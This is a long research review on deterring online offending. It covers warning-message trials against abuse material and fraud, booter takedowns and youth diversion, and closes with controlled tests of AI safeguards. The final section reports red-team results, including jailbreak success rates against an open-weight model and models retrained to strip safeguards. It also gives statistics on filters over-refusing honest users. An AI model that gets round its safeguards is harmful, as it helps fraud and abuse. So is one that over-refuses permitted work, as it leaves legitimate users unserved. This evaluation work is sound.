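*Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) compared four warnings with no warning, using "barely legal" pornography as bait. The second trial, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022), used a site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The third, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024), used "barely legal" pornography again and added messages about therapeutic help.

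| Trial | Message | People | Share who tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, "barely legal" site | None | 100 | 73% |
| | Harm to viewers | 74 | At most 62% |
| | Harm to the women shown | 65 | At most 62% |
| | Police can trace internet addresses | 81 | About 51% |
| | The material may be illegal | 99 | 48% |
| 2022, image-upload site | None | 102 | 60% |
| | Sharing sexual images of minors is a crime | 177 | 43% |
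| | The same, with an animation of an arrest | 249 | 38% |
| 2024, "barely legal" site | None | 100 | About 73% |
| | Deterrent, with an image | 117 | 35% |
| | Therapeutic | 120 | About 40% |
| | Therapeutic, with an image | 137 | 47% |

(The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published odds ratios.)

Fewer men tried to enter after seeing a warning of any kind, but the trials provide weaker evidence about which wording is best. In 2021, the gap between the strongest and weakest warnings was 14 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8, so it could be due to chance. The control groups saw no message, so some men may have left because of the extra screen rather than its words.

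The 2024 trial suggests that a message offering help can work about as well as a threatening one. However, its control group had the same size and result as the one from 2021. If the two papers used the same 100 men as controls, their findings are not independent.

CrimeSolutions rates the warnings "Effective" based on one message from each of the first two trials: the warning that the material may be illegal, and the text-only warning about sharing images. The evidence for the rating is therefore a single click by each of 478 people. CrimeSolutions says the programme's goal is to deter people from accessing child sexual exploitation material, but neither trial measured this. The researchers also did not track whether the men visited similar sites afterwards.

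The men had come to a fitness site and clicked on an advertisement, so most were probably closer to Cornish and Clarke's casual offender than to the determined one. Warnings should work best on casual offenders.

### Fraudsters and computer intruders

*The Restrictive Deterrent Effect of Warning Messages Sent to Active Romance Fraudsters* (Wang, Howell and colleagues, 2020) tested warnings on more committed offenders. The researchers took 546 email addresses from a public list of people reported for romance fraud, in which a criminal pretends to be in love with someone to get money. They randomly assigned each address to receive one of three emails. The first accused the recipient of fraud and mentioned a friend who faced five years in prison for the same offence. The second offered money for a flight to visit the sender, and the third just said "Hey".

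The researchers' server delivered 405 of the emails. Replies came from 9% of the addresses that received the threat, 17% of those that received "Hey" and 22% of those that received the offer of money. Wang and colleagues interpret this as "restrictive deterrence", meaning that offenders who fear punishment commit fewer or less serious offences without giving up crime.

A simpler explanation is that fraudsters have no reason to reply to someone who accuses them of fraud, even if they aren't afraid of prison, because that person won't send them money. An accusation without the threat of prison would have been a better comparison. The experiment also did not measure whether the fraudsters wrote to fewer victims. Of the 13 who answered the threat, seven denied the accusation, and one of those seven threatened to have the sender imprisoned for defamation.

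David Maimon and his colleagues tested warnings on intruders in decoy computers by showing some of them a banner after they broke in. *Gaming Tasks as a Method for Studying the Impact of Warning Messages* (Haddad, Sauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the banner did not immediately reduce attacks, but intruders who saw it spent less time in the system, and those who stayed longer typed different commands. Shorter break-ins may do less damage, though an intruder can copy a file quickly. Some of the intruders may also have been automated programs, which threats of punishment cannot deter.

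### The reThink chatbot on Pornhub

The decoy trials could not measure the effect of warning millions of people on a real website. In early 2021, Pornhub began showing a warning to anyone in Britain who searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added reThink, a chatbot that directed people to Stop It Now, a confidential support service run by the child protection charity Lucy Faithfull Foundation. The chatbot's replies were written in advance, not generated by AI.

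Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, report that almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. They take this as a sign that people desisted. But the study did not compare these users with similar users who saw no warning, so we can't tell how many would have searched only once anyway. Some search terms were also ambiguous, and one person could account for several sessions, for example by using private browsing.

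Searches for the banned terms fell over the project. They made up 10.1 of every 10,000 searches in July 2021, when there was only a warning, 8.0 a year later, with the chatbot running, and 8.8 in July 2023, when the chatbot was switched off for most of the month. These figures are consistent with the chatbot having a small effect. However, Pornhub had changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before the switch-off, and other things may have changed from one July to the next. The evaluators also found no difference between the original warning-only period and the final weeks, when the chatbot was back on.

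Few people accepted the offer of help. About 2.8 million displays of the chatbot led to 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the Stop It Now website, or roughly one visit for every 5,700 displays. The evaluators traced 68 calls and chats, from 46 people, to the project. These numbers still mattered to the charity, because about a fifth of its website's new users came from the chatbot.

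Most people who searched for abuse material stayed on Pornhub and watched other videos. If those videos were legal pornography, this displacement was harmless. The evaluators could not see whether some of these people later went to other websites or the dark web.

### Two large studies from 2026

Google has shown a warning above the results of searches for child sexual abuse material since 2013. In most countries, the warning mainly told people how to report such material. In February 2025, Google redesigned the warning in nine countries to put confidential help first and kept the statement that the material is illegal.

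Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, compared the change in those countries with the change in five others where Google showed no box. They measured the share of people who made another such search in the same session after making one. The new design reduced this share by 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). This is the effect of replacing one warning with another, so the effect of having a warning at all could be larger.

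Because Google changed the wording, layout and links together, the study cannot show which of them made the difference. It also had only three weeks of data from before the change, and an arrest in Denmark temporarily distorted the comparison because people searched for news about it. Several of the researchers work for Google. They acknowledge that their records cannot distinguish someone who gave up from someone who closed Google and opened a dark-web browser, and they recommend that companies run randomised trials.

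Ahmia is a dark-web search engine for sites on Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses. It blocks searches for abuse material and shows a page with a link to a free, anonymous self-help programme. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, tested eight messages and a neutral one on Ahmia. The eight messages concerned the law, harm to children, the person's ability to change, or distress, with a positive and a negative version for each theme. On seven days, Ahmia showed one of the nine messages at random for each blocked search.

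On those days people saw 162,873 warnings. They clicked a link to help after 12% of the warnings with the neutral message and about 20% of those with the most successful message, which said that searching for such images adds to the harm to children. All eight other messages did better than the neutral one. Ahmia's simpler page layout also seems to have helped, since before the study people clicked after only 8.7% of warnings, a lower rate than even the neutral message achieved with the new layout.

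The researchers found no clear change in the number of banned searches. They estimated that the odds of a search being banned fell by 8%, but the data were compatible with anything from a 25% fall to a 13% rise. The measure was also crude, because a person has to make a banned search before seeing a warning. A message could therefore reduce only later searches, and Ahmia keeps no record that links one person's searches.

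People also clicked a help button far less often in the Google study than in the Ahmia campaign (0.73% of sessions compared with 15.7% of warnings). One likely reason is that Ahmia's page offered little else to click on, while Google still showed ordinary results below the box.

### Why a click is not a crime prevented

More clicks on a help link do not mean fewer offences. Someone who clicks may be a worried relative, or may just be curious and then go back to searching. Someone frightened by the warning may close the browser at once and never be counted. The message that deters the most people could therefore get fewer clicks than a gentler one.

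*Alerting consciences to reduce cybercrime* (2022), by Moneva and colleagues, tested the wording of online advertisements meant to discourage cybercrime. Social messages drew more engagement than the others. This shows that they attracted attention, but not that they reduced crime, so evaluations of such police campaigns also need to count attacks.

People give conflicting accounts of how warnings affected them. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) surveyed more than 6,000 people who had searched for abuse material. Among those who had seen a warning, three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. But in the interviews for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, the few offenders who remembered a warning had ignored it, and one said, "I carried on". Both samples are skewed. People who agree to a survey about their offending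 may be more willing to change, while the interviewed men had been arrested, so any warnings they saw had not stopped them from offending.

### Whether warnings can backfire

None of the experiments described above found that a warning increased offending. But the two trials behind the CrimeSolutions rating used one-sided statistical tests, which can detect only an improvement, and nobody followed the participants long enough to detect a delayed reaction.

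The evidence that warnings backfire comes mostly from other kinds of behaviour. Haddad and colleagues cite a survey in which a warning about legal pornography made adults say they were more likely to comply, but had the opposite effect on adolescents. Wang and colleagues cite a study suggesting that health warnings about alcohol may have adverse effects on young adults. They also list older studies in which warnings had no effect, including one of fake coins in parking meters.

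These results are a reason to be careful about showing warnings to teenagers, who might take them as a dare or as proof that an app works. The decoy trials recruited adult men, so they do not show how a fifteen-year-old would respond to a warning about an undressing app.

### What AI developers can take from this

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Project Intercept Impact Report* (2026) lists "emerging AI platforms" among the services that now show warnings. But the experiments above tested search engines, emails and decoys, not refusals by AI models, so the right-hand column of the table is inference.

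| Part of the message | Tested effect | What it suggests for an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| The law or the police | Fewer men tried to enter decoy sites than with no message | Name the offence when the request clearly describes one |
| Harm to victims | Most clicks on help at Ahmia, but no reliable effect in the 2021 decoy trial | Mention the person in the picture when refusing to undress her |
| An offer of help | Fewer men tried to enter a decoy site; fewer repeat searches after Google's redesign | Link to a service that deals with this type of behaviour |
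| Explicit consequences | In Haddad and colleagues' laboratory game, 35 men avoided more risky sites | Say what could happen, not just "I can't help with that" |

A refusal combines a block with a message. The block prevents the misuse on that system, so the message is mainly useful for discouraging the person from trying another one. In the earlier example, where half of the blocked users switched, the net reduction in misuse was 63%. If a better message reduced switching to 40%, the reduction would be 68%. That would be a useful gain from a few sentences of text, but no experiment has yet measured whether the wording of a refusal affects switching.

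Threats of detection have to be believable. Ó Ciardha and colleagues expected warnings about tracing to be less effective on Tor, where users know they are hard to identify. An AI company whose users log in and pay by card can make such a warning more credible. In an open-weight model running on a user's own computer, the same warning would be an empty threat, and the user could remove it.

Developers also have to consider the people they warn by mistake. Google's warning sometimes appears to people looking for news about abuse cases, and an AI system will sometimes refuse a novelist or a victim who wants advice. A short statement of the rule with an offer of help would do less damage than an accusation, which would insult them. The offer could include support for victims, as Google's new box does.

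Referrals are useful only if there is a suitable service to send people to. Google could not find a suitable partner for its help message in South Korea and had not yet arranged partnerships in ten other countries. Services for people worried about their sexual interest in children may also not suit a student who wants a fake nude of a classmate, and an extortionist who wants money is unlikely to want counselling. Where a service exists, a link or button may be better than a long conversation. About 80% of reThink's users preferred its buttons to typing, and some of those who typed had poor experiences.

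People may stop noticing a message that never changes. In *Adopting a user-centred design approach for the development of on-device technology*, some of the people consulted about an app that blocks abuse material wanted users to be able to change its message so they would not become "numb" to it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also suggest varying the wording, but did not test whether this keeps a warning effective.

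AI companies could test the effects of warning messages more directly than the dark-web researchers could. A company could randomly assign accounts to receive either a neutral sentence or a fuller message when it refuses the same types of request, then count how many accounts tried again over the following month. Assigning whole accounts would mean that each user kept seeing the same kind of message. The company would still need surveys or data from its competitors to learn whether people had moved to another tool.

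## Studies of deterrence: punishment, takedowns and diversion of young hackers

A warning that mentions the police can frighten people only if they think the police might act. For decades, criminologists have studied how enforcement affects conventional crime. The best evidence on online crime comes from the market for paid denial-of-service attacks, where researchers can count attacks before and after the police intervene.

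### Certainty, severity and focused deterrence

Research associated above all with the American criminologist Daniel Nagin indicates that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the penalty. For a burglar facing a 1% chance of a two-year sentence, doubling either the chance or the sentence doubles the expected punishment, but real offenders seem to respond more to the chance. *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (Bada, Hutchings and colleagues, 2023) summarises the literature in the same way. It reports that police presence and a higher risk of arrest deter crime, while prison and longer sentences do not appear to, and may increase offending.

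Longer sentences seem unlikely to deter much cybercrime. *Interventions for cyber offenders* (van 't Zand, Matthijsse and colleagues, 2021) reports that the chance of being caught is low and that offenders think it is very low. Investigations can take years, and the police may be unable to pursue a suspect who stays abroad. Judges also hesitate to imprison young first offenders. In a large Dutch ransomware case, two young men received 240 hours of community service and a suspended prison sentence.

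Focused deterrence combines threats to known offenders with offers of help. It is meant to make punishment more certain for a few people instead of everyone. The police usually aim it at the gang members or repeat offenders behind a particular problem.

In *Focused deterrence strategies and crime control* (2018), Weisburd and co-authors combined 24 evaluations, none of them randomised trials, and found a moderate reduction in crime, though the more rigorous studies found smaller effects. Researchers have since added 26 studies, nine of them randomised, and the combined result is still a statistically significant reduction. Nine randomised trials out of 50 evaluations is a small share for a policy that many cities have adopted. The latest review, *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (2026), also reports that agencies struggle to deliver the programmes as designed and to keep them going. It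 remains unclear how much of the effect comes from the threat of punishment and how much from the offer of help.

### How researchers count paid attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites called "booters" sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, to people who could not launch them alone. Undressing apps similarly let people pay a little for a skill they lack. Teenagers have used booters to knock opponents out of online games and disrupt school exams, and many customers wrongly believe using a booter is legal.

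Many booters send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the victim's address as the sender. The servers then send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers at Cambridge run decoy servers that record these requests, which reveal who is being attacked but not who ordered the attack.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used these records to study police action, along with the running totals of attacks that booters publish to impress customers. The decoys record attacks from many competing booters, so if one closes and a customer moves to another, that customer's attacks usually still appear in the count.

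The decoys miss customers who switch to another method of attack. After a large takedown in December 2018, the decoy count levelled off, but the booters' own totals began growing again in March 2019. Collier and colleagues think booters had moved to attacks sent directly from hijacked computers, a kind of displacement that police records of burglary rarely capture.

To estimate what would have happened without police action, they fitted a model to the weekly counts from June 2016 to April 2019:

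**log(expected attacks)** = baseline + growth × week + month effects + Easter effect + effect of each intervention

They used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than independent random events would. The growth coefficient was 0.010, so attacks rose by about 1% a week, or 68% a year. The coefficient for the December 2018 takedown was −0.393, which, converted like the immobiliser coefficients, means attacks fell to 32% below the level the trend predicted.

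### Arrests, sentences and takedowns

Five events coincided with significant falls in attacks. The last column multiplies the size of each fall by its length. A 30% fall lasting ten weeks, for example, is equivalent to three weeks with no attacks.

| Event | Fall in attacks (95% interval) | Duration | Weeks of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% (25–35%) | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
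| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | 24% (15–32%) | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police take down the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | 21% (12–30%) | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% (34–46%) | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% (27–37%) | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The event with the largest total effect was the closure of the booter section on HackForums, a popular hacking forum where booters advertised and customers compared them. The forum's owner closed the section and banned the advertisements after a phone call with an FBI agent. This made booters harder to find and removed a place where users reassured one another. However, police in several countries also arrested 34 people and cautioned 101 during the 13 weeks when attacks were down, and this may have contributed to the fall.

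Sentencing had no consistent effect. Attacks fell sharply after the Mirai sentence, but other events were disrupting the market at the time, and attacks on France and Russia did not change significantly. After the vDOS sentence, attacks on Britain fell by 20% for three weeks, while those on the United States and Germany barely changed. Offenders may pay more attention to a court case in their own country.

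The effect of arrests is harder to isolate because the police often seized websites at the same time. They arrested the alleged operators of two booters in September and October 2016, and neither set of arrests was followed by a significant fall in attacks. Collier and colleagues leave open whether takedowns work without arrests, though an operator in custody cannot quickly open a replacement site.

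Police action can also provoke offenders. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, probably in revenge.

These estimates probably overstate the effect of enforcement. Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell below the level their model predicted, and then matched those periods to events. When police act often, a fall with some other cause may follow an arrest or a sentence by chance. The December 2018 takedown also came just before Christmas, when attacks may fall anyway.

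A separate study of that takedown, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), found a smaller effect. It examined traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers and found only a temporary reduction. One booter had registered a spare domain in advance, and that domain was among the world's million most popular sites three days after the seizure. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), an account of the same research, explains that the FBI had seized the websites that sold the attacks, while the servers that amplify them probably remained online.

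### The police advertisements

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee, that such attacks are illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on Britain and the United States, with both counts set to 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the trend had a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the advertisements ran, the slope was −0.1 for Britain and 6.8 for the United States. Attacks on Britain began to grow again a few months after the advertisements ended.

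The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Collier and colleagues think it discouraged newcomers by correcting their belief that the attacks were legal, more than by changing how they judged the risk of prison. In situational terms, it removed an excuse. If they are right, the message stopped growth in the attacks nationwide for more than half a year.

But only Britain had the advertising campaign, and other events there may have contributed to the effect. A British teenager received a suspended sentence in the vDOS case just as the campaign began. British police were also visiting suspected users at home and inviting them to workshops. In January 2018, people saw the advertisements about 12,700 times and clicked on them 517 times, which is a modest reach for such a large effect.

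Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, tested whether the result would replicate. They studied seven campaigns that ran in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022. For each campaign, they compared the change in attacks on the country where it ran with the change in similar countries that had no campaign.

Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30% during one of the three Dutch campaigns. The study did not evaluate the third Dutch campaign because it began so soon after the second. The early British result has therefore not proved to be a general finding.

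The advertisements may still have some effect. In Denmark, attacks fell by 27%, but the standard error implies a range from a fall of about 52% to a rise of 12%. Moneva and Leukfeldt also removed comparison countries whose earlier trends did not match, which left only three or four for each campaign. With so few countries, the analysis could miss even a useful effect.

The campaigns also reached only some of the attackers. In records from one booter, 48% of attacks on the Netherlands came from inside the country. If that is typical, advertisements that persuaded a fifth of Dutch customers to stop would reduce attacks on the Netherlands by only about 10%. The messages also differed, with all the British advertisements warning about the law and some of the later ones appealing to fellow gamers. A trial that randomly assigned towns or weeks to receive the advertisements would be more informative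 than another comparison of countries.

### The global takedowns of 2022 and 2023

The largest operation so far gave researchers another chance to test the effect of takedowns. In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Police seized 13 more domains in May 2023. The NCA also set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them, to make customers suspicious of every new site.

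*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the sites, their visitors and the attacks. Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in the second wave returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. The returning sites often used almost the same names as the originals but drew 80% to 90% fewer visits.

The number of attacks recovered even though those visits did not. Vu and colleagues found that attacks were down for six weeks at most after the first wave and did not clearly fall after the second. New booters may have replaced the old ones, or customers may have changed methods.

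Even the six-week fall may not be entirely due to the takedown. Vu and colleagues ran the same kind of model on four sets of records and included Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The percentages below are calculated from their coefficients.

| Records | First wave, December 2022 | Second wave, May 2023 | Christmas 2021, no takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoy servers | −39% | +27%* | −37% |
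| AmpPot decoy servers | −43% | −33%* | +24%* |
| NETSCOUT, attacks of the type booters favour | −16% | +3%* | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | 0%* | −9%* |

(* Not statistically significant.)

In two of the four datasets, attacks fell about as much over an ordinary Christmas as after the largest takedown in the market's history. The AmpPot records are contrary evidence, so the takedown probably had some effect. Vu and colleagues accept that their estimate is an upper bound. They had helped the police choose which booters to seize, so they had no obvious reason to play down the results.

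If attacks did fall by 30% for six weeks, the first wave prevented about 1.8 weeks' worth, or 3% to 4% of a year's attacks. A reduction of that size may still be worthwhile during school holidays, when young people have more time to launch attacks.

The seizures had more effect on some operators. Twenty-three of the 48 booters in the first wave never returned, and the owners of two of them advertised their domains and code for sale or looked for freelance work. Nine of the 11 booters in the second wave had already survived the first, so it is unsurprising that they all came back. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns mainly remove operators with little commitment to the business.

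Most of the customers seem to have been casual users. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies or similar services that hide a user's address, and none came through Tor. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that it would be a victory if booters became a niche service for committed criminals instead of an easy tool for teenagers.

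Attitudes also changed. Five years earlier, HackForums users had mostly mocked the abilities of the British police. After the takedowns, some discussed the risk of arrest, and the claim that booters are legal had become much less common. This change may outlast the fall in attacks, but it is unclear from forum posts whether their authors bought fewer attacks.

### Schemes that divert young hackers

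Cyber Choices (2026), the National Crime Agency's programme for young people, combines deterrence with social prevention. It is for people at risk of committing, or about to commit, crimes such as hacking and denial-of-service attacks. Police teams explain the Computer Misuse Act, the British law against hacking, and point participants towards lawful training and careers. Some receive a warning letter or a home visit, and some attend a day-long workshop with a parent.

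The theory is plausible because many of these offenders want a challenge more than money. But Van 't Zand and colleagues note that a police visit may become a "badge of honour" or teach a hacker to hide better, and they say that only research can show how different offenders respond.

Bada and colleagues invited 182 people who had received a letter, a visit or a workshop to complete an anonymous survey, but only 23 did. Of the 20 who answered the questions about later behaviour, 14 reported no further offending, which is 8% of everyone invited. People who had continued to offend had good reason not to answer a survey that the NCA had forwarded.

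Offending scores fell from 10.8 to 0.5 among people who had attended a workshop and from 2.6 to 0.6 among people who had received only a letter or a visit. The two groups did not differ significantly afterwards. The study had no comparison group that the police had left alone. Six people said they had stopped for other reasons, such as growing up, and one complained that the police had turned up years after he quit.

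The National Crime Agency has since used police records to measure proven reoffending in a much larger group, everyone referred to its programme between December 2017 and April 2025. According to AMLP Forum's *NCA finds that its cyber prevent reoffending initiative is associated with reduced reoffending rates*, participants reoffended less than similar offenders outside the programme. This is encouraging, but the groups may have differed in motivation or family support. Proven reoffending is also a poor measure of hacking, because the police detect so little hacking.

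A randomised trial of another kind of diversion shows how such comparisons can mislead. The British charity WithYou (2026) assigned 364 young people to either a structured drug programme or a single session of basic advice. Those in the programme reoffended slightly more than those who got only the advice. But the two groups' combined reoffending rate was 26%, well below the national benchmark of 32.5%, so the programme would have looked like a success if it had only been compared with the benchmark.

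The Dutch police and prosecution service run Hack_Right, a programme that can replace or supplement punishment for young first offenders. Participants may apologise to their victims, learn what the law allows, and practise legal hacking with a company. They must have technical skill and want to take part, so the programme selects people who might have stopped offending anyway.

The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Hack_Right* describes an evaluation of 14 completed pilots, based on 28 interviews with participants and staff. Interviews can show whether a scheme runs as planned, but not whether it prevents crime. Schiks, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt (2024), in *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers?*, acknowledge that no intervention has yet been shown to prevent reoffending among juvenile hackers.

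The evidence for diversion is stronger outside cybercrime. Police Professional's *Support, not prosecution, cuts child reoffending, review finds* reports on international evidence that tailored support for children arrested for a first or minor offence reduces reoffending. Young hackers may respond the same way, although many of them have little in common with children arrested for theft or fighting beyond being lonely or bored.

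Bada and colleagues recommend a randomised trial, which police could easily run by email. In April 2026, according to headlines collected by the security company Aviatrix, European police emailed 75,000 people to ask them to stop launching denial-of-service attacks. If police first sent such emails to a random half of the addresses, they could later check which addresses appeared in the records of newly seized booters.

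### From booters to AI misuse

Denial-of-service attacks resemble AI misuse in some ways, but applying these results to AI is still an inference.

To deter offenders, police must be able to trace them. Police could write to booter customers because the sites kept accounts and email addresses. A company that runs an AI system has similar records, but a person who runs an open-weight model at home leaves none with a provider. He may still reveal himself by how he uses the output. An extortionist has to contact his victim, and a student who makes a picture to amuse his friends has to show it to them. In such cases, police and schools may have more success investigating how an image spread than which tool made it.

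The location of the service also matters. In the first wave of takedowns, 88% of the seized domains were registered in the United States, where the FBI could act quickly. In the second wave the share was 69%, which suggests that some operators had moved out of reach. Operators of undressing apps could do the same. Measures aimed at users avoid part of this problem, because police can warn people in their own country about a site wherever its owner lives.

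Casual users and committed operators call for different measures. Many booter customers did not know they were breaking the law, and some students who make fake nudes probably don't either. Telling casual users clearly what the law is when they search for a tool is cheap enough to be worth testing, although the police advertisements had mixed results. An operator who earns a living from the tool already knows the risk and will probably reopen after a seizure, but repeated takedowns can still make the service less reliable and harder for beginners to find.

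The police may achieve more by acting against services that many offenders share, such as HackForums and PayPal, than by pursuing individual users. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the rest may have gone to other booters, and vDOS probably remained profitable, but it clearly lost customers because of the extra friction. Some booters also resell attacks from larger ones. In the records of the seized sites, ten suppliers accounted for 97% of the automated requests.

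Undressing apps similarly depend on payment companies, hosts and search engines, so pressure on those companies could affect many apps at once. That pressure would do little about models people have already downloaded. Unlike a booter, which needs working servers for every attack it sells, a downloaded image generator keeps working after the site that distributed it is gone.

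## Controlled tests of AI model safeguards

Researchers can test a safeguard without waiting for anyone to commit a crime. They give an AI model the requests an offender might make and grade how much its answers would help. The grade depends on what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards let through. To separate the two, researchers compare models with intact safeguards to models with weakened or removed safeguards. This comparison helps estimate the blocked share *b* in the earlier calculation of net reduction, but not how many blocked users switch to another tool.

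### A British test of help with fraud

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, published a large controlled test of AI model safeguards in February 2026. Mai and colleagues chose three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and "CEO scams", in which a criminal impersonates an executive to make an employee transfer money. They wrote separate versions of each crime for a lone offender without technical skills, a lone offender with technical skills, and an organised group.

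Each of the nine scenarios followed a fraud through six stages, from planning and research on the victim to avoiding detection and reaching more targets. Models received two prompts per stage, for a total of twelve consecutive prompts. Police and policy experts checked that the scenarios were realistic. Some prompts stated the criminal purpose and others hid it. Testing 14 models, several at more than one setting, produced 20,088 combinations, and the researchers ran each one five times.

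They graded every response on two six-point scales.

| Score | Ready-to-use help | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal or no response | Refusal or no response |
| 2 | Generic information | About what a basic web search finds |
| 3 | A draft that needs more work | Better organised than manual research |
| 4 | Material an offender could use at once | Detailed guidance, including how to fix problems |
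| 5 | A tool that works under human supervision | New insights and hard-to-find details |
| 6 | A tool that works almost by itself | Predictions of future developments |

Two of the 14 models were open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards. They gave ready-to-use help much more often than the average.

| Result | Ready-to-use help | Information |
|---|---|---|
| All models, score of 1 or 2 | 88.5% | 67.5% |
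| All models, score of 4 or higher | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| The two altered models, score of 4 or higher | 22.5% | 10.7% |

The figures for all models include the two altered ones, which made up about one in 15 of the settings tested, so the rate of ready-to-use help from the other twelve must have been about 4.4%. The altered models produced usable material about five times as often as the rest, but detailed information only about one and a half times as often. They were fairly small and may have stored less information. Mistral Medium, an unaltered model, had the best average score for information when prompts hid the criminal purpose.

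The comparison cannot isolate the effect of safeguards, because the study did not include either altered model in its original form. The averages also depend on which models the researchers picked. More than half of the settings used Claude models from the AI company Anthropic, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the least ready-to-use help of all when the purpose was hidden. With fewer Claude models, the 88.5% would probably have been lower.

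Models gave more help when the prompts disguised the offender's intent, though most answers were still generic. The offender's technical skill made little difference to the answers, and simple attempts to switch off a model's safeguards had almost no effect. Mai and colleagues expect that more sophisticated attempts would be more effective.

Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the responses. Its agreement with human experts on ready-to-use help was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 between the experts. These judgements can be difficult. For example, one response that scored four for ready-to-use help came from an altered model that supplied backstories for fake dating profiles and advised the user to be "authentic and honest".

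Neither the experts nor GPT-4.1 is an offender. A beginner may fail with material that an expert considers ready to use, and a professional fraudster may already have something better. The experts also judged from experience what a web search would have found, since nobody ran the searches. A stronger test would randomly give some people a model and others only a search engine, then compare how well the two groups did on a harmless version of the task.

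The results also date quickly. Few responses scored five or six because those scores required more independence than the tested models had. Later models can work alone for much longer, and their safeguards have changed, so they could give more or less help in the same study.

Even an accurate test score would not measure how much crime a safeguard prevents. A romance fraudster also has to find victims, keep up the deception for weeks and move the money without his bank noticing. If writing messages was not the difficult step, a model that refuses to write them may prevent few scams. Researchers can learn whether misuse falls only by studying changes to systems in public use, such as the restrictions on the chatbot Grok.

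The test covered only text, so it has little bearing on the student who wants a fake nude picture. AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes plans to test image, audio and video generation, as well as the consumer apps that other companies build on AI models. AISI is also analysing anonymised records of real use, which could show what people who misuse AI ask for.

### How hard safeguards are to defeat

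Some safeguards take almost no effort to defeat. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they were comparing a competitor's product with their own. But SaferAI, an outside non-profit, found similar weakness in an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks and none of its tasks in "dual-use" biology, which could serve either medicine or weapons.

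A success rate for simple attacks does not measure how much time or money a skilled attacker would need to defeat the stronger models. Even if 100 attacks all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Monitoring and account bans matter even when a filter is good. A provider that notices repeated attempts to get past the filter can close the account after the fifth or tenth, which leaves the attacker with much worse odds. Downloaded models lack this protection because nobody monitors the attempts.

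### Honest users whom a filter refuses

Tests like these can make an overcautious model look ideal. Mai and colleagues asked only for criminal help, so a model that refused every request would have had a perfect score. To judge a filter, a developer also needs to know how often it refuses honest users, a problem researchers call over-refusal.

When misuse is rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter refuses are honest. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a misuse, and a filter refuses 95% of misuses and 0.5% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it refuses 95 of the 100 misuses and about 5,000 honest requests, so about 98% of the requests it refuses are honest.

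Mistaken refusals affect some users more than others. A filter for hacking rarely blocks a request for a recipe, but it may often block people who defend networks for a living. If 1% of honest requests concern computer security, and the filter refuses half of those but no others, the developer could truthfully report an over-refusal rate of 0.5% while security staff found the system nearly useless. A separate rate for each subject would be much more informative.

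Stricter filters make this worse, but the provider can improve the trade-off by checking who the user is. It could apply a looser filter to a security company that has proved its identity than to an anonymous account, just as a pharmacist can order drugs that other customers cannot.

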